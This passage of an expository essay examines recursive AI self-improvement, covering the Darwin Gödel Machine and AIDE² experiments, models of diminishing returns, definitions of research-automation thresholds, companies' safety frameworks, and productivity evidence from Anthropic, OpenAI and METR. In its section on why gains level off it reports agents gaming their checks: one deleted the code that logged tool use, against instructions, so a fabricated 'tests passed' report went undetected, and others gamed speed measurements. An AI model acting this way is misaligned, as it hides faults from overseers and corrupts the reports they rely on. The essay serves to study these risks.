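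The main weakness of this comparison is that the full run cost about $22,000 and the control only about $10,000. Part of that difference arises because agents that work go on to more tests, but the extra spending may also explain some of the extra gain. The SWE-bench result also comes from a single run of the full system. The Polyglot evidence is somewhat firmer, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three times on a smaller set of tasks. The full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, well above the control's 28 per cent.

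The archive mattered even more than the self-editing. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, the best SWE-bench score was 23 per cent. Much of the machine's success therefore depended on a search rule that people wrote and the agents could not edit.

Later designs address this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure reflects the ability to improve more closely than the agent's own test score does. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the edits, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

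### Weco's ignition test

In July 2026, the company Weco AI made a stronger claim, presenting its system AIDE² as the "first experimental evidence" that RSI works, as Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reported. Four days earlier, Weco had published its own scale of four levels of RSI. According to the software company iCompaas, the scale's principle is that some part of every system stays frozen, and at higher levels that part is further up the chain. Autoresearch keeps the research agent frozen, while AIDE² rewrites it and so ranks higher. Weco calls this RSI because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

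*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Weco's full paper from September, describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts. It has a fixed dollar budget for each task and sees a public score as it works. An automatic check then scores its final solutions on hidden data and averages the results into one grade. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the research agent's code. The rewritten agent becomes the new starting point only if its grade beats the best so far.

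In eight days, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, the product of two years of human engineering, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four benchmarks not used in the selection. One involved improving a weather-forecasting model, a kind of work absent from the selection tasks. The starting agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an earlier research agent, so the eight days of improvement built on existing human engineering.

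The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the starting agent always refined its best solution. It also gives the underlying model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes produced the gain. At least one of them, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, had no effect, since it never altered a choice when they replayed it.

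The research agents always ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the rewriting agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks, budgets and acceptance rule also stayed the same. More importantly, Weco's commercial agent did all the rewriting in the main run, and the improved agents never took over. In this respect the run is closer to the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where the improver stayed the same, than to the full system.

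Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and put it in charge of the rewriting for three new runs of 50 steps each. The commercial agent did the same job in three other runs that started from the same code. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the commercial one. The improved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the commercial agent took about 40. But results varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

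AIDE² has therefore improved repeatedly, and its improvements carry over to new tasks, but there is not yet evidence that they make it better at improving itself. A more informative test would also have the starting agent do the rewriting, under the same conditions as the final agent and over enough runs to average out luck. The obstacle is cost, since every extra run requires building and grading dozens of research agents.

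### Why the gains level off

A fixed underlying model limits what any scaffold can achieve. A better scaffold can stop a model from losing track of its work or damaging a file, but once those failures are gone, the tasks still unsolved are mostly ones the model can't do. Some scaffold improvements also suit only the model they were developed with. The best Polyglot agent more than doubled the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, the model used to test it during the search, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8 per cent against the starting agent's 35.6. The SWE-bench agent transferred much better, raising the same Claude model's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent.

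The easy gains also tend to come first. AIDE² accepted two of its first six proposals, then five of the next 93, and none of the last fourteen. Each accepted proposal raises the standard for the next, and the obvious faults in the code run out. Improvement also slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The article describes a method for getting past this limit, developed by a team that includes NVIDIA researchers.

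Scores can also rise without any real improvement. Zhang and colleagues documented a case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its result, reporting that all the tests had passed when it had run none. To catch this, the scaffold recorded markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checking program looked for copies of those markers in the model's text. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker had nothing to detect and the fault remained. An agent that had actually reduced the fault scored 1.67, so a loop that kept only the top scorer would have discarded it.

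The agents in that experiment could not see the checking code, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they could. Hidden scores may have helped AIDE² as well. Srikanth and colleagues gave AIDE²'s agents the task of speeding up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether each measured gain held up in real use. The starting agent gamed the measurement in 55 per cent of 38 cases and the final agent in 32 per cent, although the loop had not directly rewarded honesty.

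Even a legitimate fix to a scoring script can make progress hard to judge. The final AIDE² agent included a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed this fault when it might have exploited it. But a working script can also raise the grade without any improvement in research ability, so part of a rise in scores may come from better measurement.

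### When more spending stops paying

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple model of this levelling off. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach the top. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let P and Q be the amounts spent on people and on agents, and p and q the rates at which that spending finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

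λe^(−pP − qQ) + (1 − λ)e^(−pP).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Spending more on agents never reduces the second term.

Suppose that agents can reach half the apples, and that $1,000 spent on agents finds reachable apples five times as fast as $1,000 spent on people (q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, with spending in thousands). At first, agents are the better buy. After about $2,800, they have found three-quarters of the apples they can reach, and the next dollar finds as many apples whether it is spent on agents or people. From then on, a sensible manager pays people. If the manager instead compares an all-agent team with an all-human team, the agents stay ahead until each team has spent about $6,600. Agents can therefore look better than people in such a comparison long after further spending on them has stopped being worthwhile.

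The model also implies that one agent may do as much as a person does in a week, while two agents do much less than two people because the first has already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the estimate is rough. Agents can improve a human-optimised program beyond what people had achieved, but if they start from the original, unoptimised program, they stall well short of the human record.

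Their best evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human idea, a new optimiser called Muon, saved 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by applying standard programming tricks. However, their model is deliberately simple and leaves out the cost of experiments, the help agents give human researchers, and the way a deep human discovery can make new, easy discoveries possible.

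METR put a similar idea into practice in July 2026 with its expenditure horizon. Unlike METR's time horizon, it expresses in dollars how cost-effectively agents solve a problem, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* explains. This requires comparing the costs of human labour, computing power for experiments, and running the AI itself, which is difficult because they are so different. The first results, on the NanoGPT speedrun, were underwhelming, though The Decoder adds that the measure misses some things and that newer models could produce different results. If the apple-picking model is right, the figure will also depend on how much agents have already optimised the code.

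Newer systems have since achieved more. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that an automated research system from the start-up Recursive set new records on three benchmarks, including the speedrun and a version of Karpathy's autoresearch task. In a company announcement published by Amazon (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the system could outperform years of human optimisation and predicted that its advantage would compound. The records are evidence against any fixed estimate of what agents can achieve, but they are consistent with the apple-picking model, in which a better AI model or scaffold brings a burst of progress. They don't show the compounding that Socher predicted.

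Self-improvement compounds only if the optimisations that agents find make the next generation of agents more capable. In Cunningham and Shetty's version of recursive self-improvement, each generation finds every optimisation it can, and the next generation's ability depends on the total found. Progress then sustains itself only if enough new optimisations lie just beyond the agents' current ability. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling has to yield enough new optimisations to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² could test this condition, because neither trained a new underlying model.

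## The threshold: what it means to match the best human AI researchers

People chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules for the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², so neither system had to decide what was worth researching. An AI system that took over a laboratory's research would have to decide that itself. Writers who predict that AI will "match the best human researchers" often don't say how much of the job they mean, and the date they expect depends heavily on this.

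### Four versions of the threshold

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: thinking of ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (including writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The versions of the threshold differ mainly in how many of these stages AI must handle.

The least demanding version is matching the best engineers at writing code. If a researcher suspected that a new filter for the training text would help, an AI system at this level could write the filter, set up two small training runs to compare, and fix any crashes as well as the company's best engineer. It would not need to know whether the filter was worth testing. But engineering involves some judgment that automatic tests don't capture. Chan and colleagues mention large training runs, where the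 people monitoring them rely on rules of thumb and sometimes intervene during the run.

A more demanding version is matching the best researchers' research taste, which is their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. A system with this skill would choose the filter over nine other ideas for a week of computing time. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they outperformed human experts. That is easier than a researcher's job, because someone else had already thought of the ideas and narrowed the choice to two.

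R&D automatability, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, requires AI to do the whole job at the same cost as human researchers. A system that needed $50 million of computing to replace one researcher would not meet this definition.

Building a successor alone, which is Favaro and Clark's standard, is in some ways a less demanding threshold than the others, although it sounds like the highest. A system would meet it even by spending ten years of a company's revenue to build a slightly worse version of itself. A company could also reach R&D automatability without any AI system building a successor alone, if people still approved each training run.

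R&D automatability seems the most useful of the four for judging the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI), because it marks when a company's progress no longer depends on how many good researchers it can hire.

### Why the comparison is with the best people, and only in one field

Frontier companies already employ many of the best AI researchers. A system as good as an average programmer could add to their work but not replace them. If progress depends on a few people's decisions about what to test, thousands of average artificial researchers would run more experiments without improving those decisions. But in routine tuning, many attempts can make up for a lack of insight, as with Karpathy's autoresearch agent. A system could therefore take over the routine parts of AI research well before it matched the best researchers.

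Who counts as the best AI researcher depends on the task. The engineer who writes the fastest code for a chip may have poor ideas about neural network architecture. A system that matched the best person at every task would be better than any single researcher, so this is a stricter standard than being able to replace even an outstanding one.

The comparison covers only AI research because the loop needs no other skill. Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into narrow capability, C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, C₂, which produces economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency includes C₁ but not C₂, so a system that was very bad at managing a shop or negotiating a contract could still satisfy it.

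They also suggest how AI might gain one of the two capabilities without the other. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Ordinary growth in training might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where computers can check the results, while its other practical skills stall for lack of data. If this happened, successive models could improve very quickly inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy changed little, and anyone watching employment or economic growth for a warning would miss the improvement.

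Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification. They think abilities useful for optimising algorithms would probably extend to much of mathematics and to programming in general, so there would be wider effects, but very uneven ones. How weak the system could be elsewhere also depends on which version of the threshold it meets. A superb coder can be ignorant of almost everything else, but a system that decides what a company should research has to interpret ambiguous results and judge which abilities its successors will need. It is harder to imagine a system doing that well while failing at most other intellectual work.

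### How one system becomes a workforce

A person needs decades of education and practice to become a leading researcher, and a company that finds one cannot make another. A trained model is a file, so the company pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues expect that automated researchers could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people.

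Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show the scale. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and trains a model that equals the best of them. It sets aside 100,000 chips to run the model, and each working copy occupies ten, so it can run 10,000 copies. Each copy works five times as fast as a person and for four times as many hours a year. Together the copies do

10,000 × 5 × 4 = 200,000

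researcher-years of work every year, or 200 times as much as the human staff. If they then find a way to run the model on half as many chips, the workforce doubles without anyone being hired. A better version of the model can replace every copy at once, whereas a person who learns something useful has to teach it to colleagues one at a time.

Progress would not necessarily be 200 times as fast. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a second agent adds much less than the first for a similar reason. The larger workforce would also need to run many more experiments, and chips can't be used for experiments while they are running the researchers.

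The cost of AI labour determines how suddenly the research workforce grows. Suppose a human researcher costs $1 million a year, and so does enough AI to do the same work. A company at this point has just reached R&D automatability, but a $1 billion budget still buys 1,000 researchers' worth of work, so its research need not change dramatically that day. From then on, though, it can expand its research as fast as it can buy computing power, without searching for rare people. The price of AI labour also falls as chips and algorithms improve. Once it has dropped tenfold, the same budget buys the work of 10,000 researchers. If that drop took a decade, the company would have time to adapt, but if it took a year, the threshold would feel much more sudden.

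Chan and colleagues point out that a bigger AI workforce would produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review each day. The company might meanwhile employ fewer researchers, and those who remained could lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. In some ways, though, AI agents are easier to oversee than people, because they leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Whether oversight gets better or worse depends partly on whether the company spends the time it saves on checking or on more research.

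### Whether there is a sharp threshold

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI becomes able to do the tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If the AI works a hundred times as fast as people, it finishes those tasks in 0.9 days. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times as fast as before. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the project would take ten days, so the speed-up could never be more than tenfold.

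In general, if AI does a share s of the work at k times the human speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster. With k at 100, automating half the work roughly doubles the pace. Automating 90 per cent multiplies it by about nine, 99 per cent by 50, and all of it by 100.

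RSI doesn't begin at any single point on this curve, since AI contributes something from the start. But the gains are very uneven. Automating the first 90 per cent of the work makes research about nine times as fast, and most of the remaining gain comes from the last few per cent. A company that had automated 99 per cent could double its pace again by automating the one day's work in a hundred that people still did. People might spend some of that day checking results and approving the next step, so the commercial reward for removing human control would be greatest when AI was already doing nearly everything else.

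Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in the use of computing power. In one of their examples, training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose two processes each use 50 of the 100 units needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5 units, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Another hundredfold improvement to that process would save less than half a unit. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its natural limit. Chip code that already achieves half of the greatest possible efficiency can at most double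 in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most at first with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with network layouts, which take more.

These calculations assume that the human part of the work stays the same, and it might not. If AI labour became very cheap, a team could test 50 ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best five, and the human share would shrink. It could also grow, since Chan and colleagues suggest that automation may shift people towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If checking turned the ten human days into 20, the project would take 20.9 days and the speed-up would fall below five. A list of the tasks people still do, and how long each takes, would therefore be more informative than an announcement that AI had reached the threshold.

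### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, replaces the single threshold with a series of milestones. The first is the superhuman coder, a system that does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and at a low enough cost to run many copies. The second, the superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard in all of AI research, including the parts that need taste. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher, is vastly better at AI research than the best human. The last, artificial superintelligence, is vastly better than the best human at every intellectual task.

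The forecast behind the scenario estimated how much faster AI research would progress at each milestone than with people alone: 5 times for the superhuman coder, then 25, 250 and 2,000 times for the next three milestones. The scenario placed the superhuman coder in March 2027 and the others within about a year of it.

The factor of five is already a strong claim, because by the formula above, automating coding alone could make research five times as fast only if coding had taken at least four-fifths of the time. The factor could be higher if plentiful code also let researchers learn more from each experiment, for example by catching bugs before a run began. The later figures also depend on taste improving and on many discoveries remaining to be made.

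In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model with a different first milestone, an automated coder that could replace a project's entire coding staff. This milestone resembles R&D automatability but covers only coding, and it does not require comparing AI with one exceptional engineer. The group's new forecast put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group now expected smaller gains from partly automated research before then. The 90 per cent example also suggests smaller gains, since the people who remain in the process limit its pace.

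### The thresholds that companies have set

AI companies need thresholds they can act on. The table compares the AI research thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Each company combines a test of what AI could do with a test of how fast AI is progressing.

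| Company and version | Test of ability | Test of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
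| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Models could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | The use of AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate |

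Meeting either test is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold or OpenAI's Critical one. Google DeepMind treats its two as separate thresholds.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold acceleration. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If a normal year brought three times as much compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would grow ninefold. In a year at double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine). Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 because an earlier wording could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. That would be easier to achieve, since twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In the 100-day example, AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace, and at least four-fifths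 to reach OpenAI's fivefold acceleration.

A test of pace is measurable, but its result comes late. OpenAI calls its version a "lagging indicator". Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's test is somewhat more timely because it also counts a doubling that the company expects. Anthropic still has to judge whether the acceleration came from automation or from more staff and chips.

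Tests of ability could give earlier warning, but they are vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI has never defined a "superhuman" research scientist. The word needs a definition because AI systems already surpass people at some narrow research tasks. The critique also points out that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI alone judged whether it had crossed a line that could require it to stop work.

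Anthropic has found its own ability test difficult to apply. From March 2025 it had a lower threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy two weeks later, and the version in the table has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic can more easily rule out that a model could replace a whole research staff, but that test gives it less warning that full automation is approaching. It concedes in the policy that earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible.

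Anthropic has another threshold that could apply sooner, for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. The company expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Such a model could be far less capable than the best researchers, as long as it does enough of the work for people to rely on it.

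The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic recommends that any company past its threshold make a strong argument that theft, misuse by insiders and dangerous goals in the models will not lead to catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems.

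OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company placed the same model at Critical for cybersecurity and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Reaching a Critical threshold therefore does not automatically keep a model off the market, and much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

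Companies also publish figures on how much AI contributes to their work, such as the productivity of staff who use it. These figures could show gradual change that the formal thresholds miss. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the companies have not named any level at which the figures would trigger limits. The figures could therefore rise steadily for years without requiring anyone to act.

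### Whether the missing ability is introspection

All these versions measure AI against human researchers or the pace of their work. Some writers instead put the threshold at the point where each gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed another threshold in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They argue that a system may need introspection, the ability to simulate its own operations and work out what to change, before it can keep improving itself without outside help.

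The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began to ask in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought that below some minimum complexity, each machine would produce a simpler one. Above it, machines could produce others more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". His self-reproducing machine consisted of a working mechanism and a tape that described the whole machine.

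Zhang, Yuan and Zhang connect this to Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints itself. They construct a more elaborate program that reproduces its own code and runs it on a simulated computer inside itself, where it can examine its behaviour before changing anything. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, so even a fully introspective system would have no guarantee of progress.

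Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can monitor their own reasoning to some extent, but nobody has shown that they have complete access to their own workings. As evidence of this limit, they cite experiments in which models revised their own answers. The gains usually stopped after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions sometimes made the answers worse.

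This evidence fits their hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. The models in those experiments had to judge their own answers, whereas an AI laboratory can run tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also describe another cause of stagnation, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. They note that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. They acknowledge that their theorem shows that introspective programs can exist but leaves open whether language models could become introspective. They also have no scale for measuring how close a model is to being introspective.

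The more serious difficulty is identifying what is doing the improving. A bare language model does lack a usable description of its own parameters, but a whole laboratory already has one in its training code, data, logs and parameter file, and AI agents can read and edit much of this. Von Neumann's machine also kept its description on a separate tape. Where the laboratory's description is incomplete, its agents can still test their changes, as human engineers do.

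Introspection therefore seems unnecessary for matching the best human AI researchers, though it could help a lot. An AI system that could predict how a change would affect a model like itself would need fewer experiments to find a good change. It would have a kind of research taste that no human has, and it might keep improving in areas where nobody has written a reliable test.

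## How close current systems are to that threshold

In October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. METR reached this conclusion after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true because automating half of the work is enough to roughly double its pace. But much of the evidence for them comes from companies that choose what to publish.

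### Anthropic's internal data

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of no growth. Some of this work would not have happened without Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the job estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

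Claude also needs less correction than it used to. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days.

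Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, conditions that suit AI well.

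Agents had more freedom in the AI safety project from April 2026, where they designed every experiment. They had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, around ten times as many as the two people worked, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

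Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

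The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so this result does not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 cases where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20 per cent. If every research decision resembled one set or the other, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 per cent would beat the researchers overall only when they went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because the models were tested on the same cases.

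### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that target in an October 2025 livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. This is well short of replacing a research staff, because people still have to define the tasks and judge the results.

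Much of the data that OpenAI published with the announcement measures how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

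OpenAI's figures on supervision are more informative about the threshold. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. They were much better at troubleshooting. Attendance fell at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

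### Why code counts and self-reports can mislead

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the rise implies for research. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code means eight times as many projects. If researchers also use agents to write code they would once have skipped, the gain is smaller. Kwa concluded that under every standard economic model considered, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, but an agent that writes thirty lines where an engineer would have written ten triples the amount of code without getting more done.

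Staff estimates have a different problem, which is that they may be too high. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what the median answer would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up AI and its technical staff did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

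People may be answering an easier question, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI. If tasks that used to take half of a researcher's week become ten times faster with AI, the researcher could easily feel several times more productive, but the whole week's work is only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

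METR's distrust of self-reports comes largely from an experiment it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

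Coding agents have improved so much since then that this slowdown no longer applies. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that dropped out. Developers who rely on AI have good reason to avoid a study that forbids it half the time, or to hold back the tasks on which it would help most. The method that showed people's overconfidence in 2025 has therefore become much harder to use.

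In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. They estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025, around when METR's experiment was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is another reason to treat such estimates as rough.

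### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, as they should be if AI is speeding up research. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

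Including unreleased models considerably changes this result. The scores of Anthropic's recent internal models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, with the arrival of Mythos, and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

The estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

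A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first acceleration, in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration a year later. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgment. This makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether AI caused the acceleration than whether progress accelerated at all.

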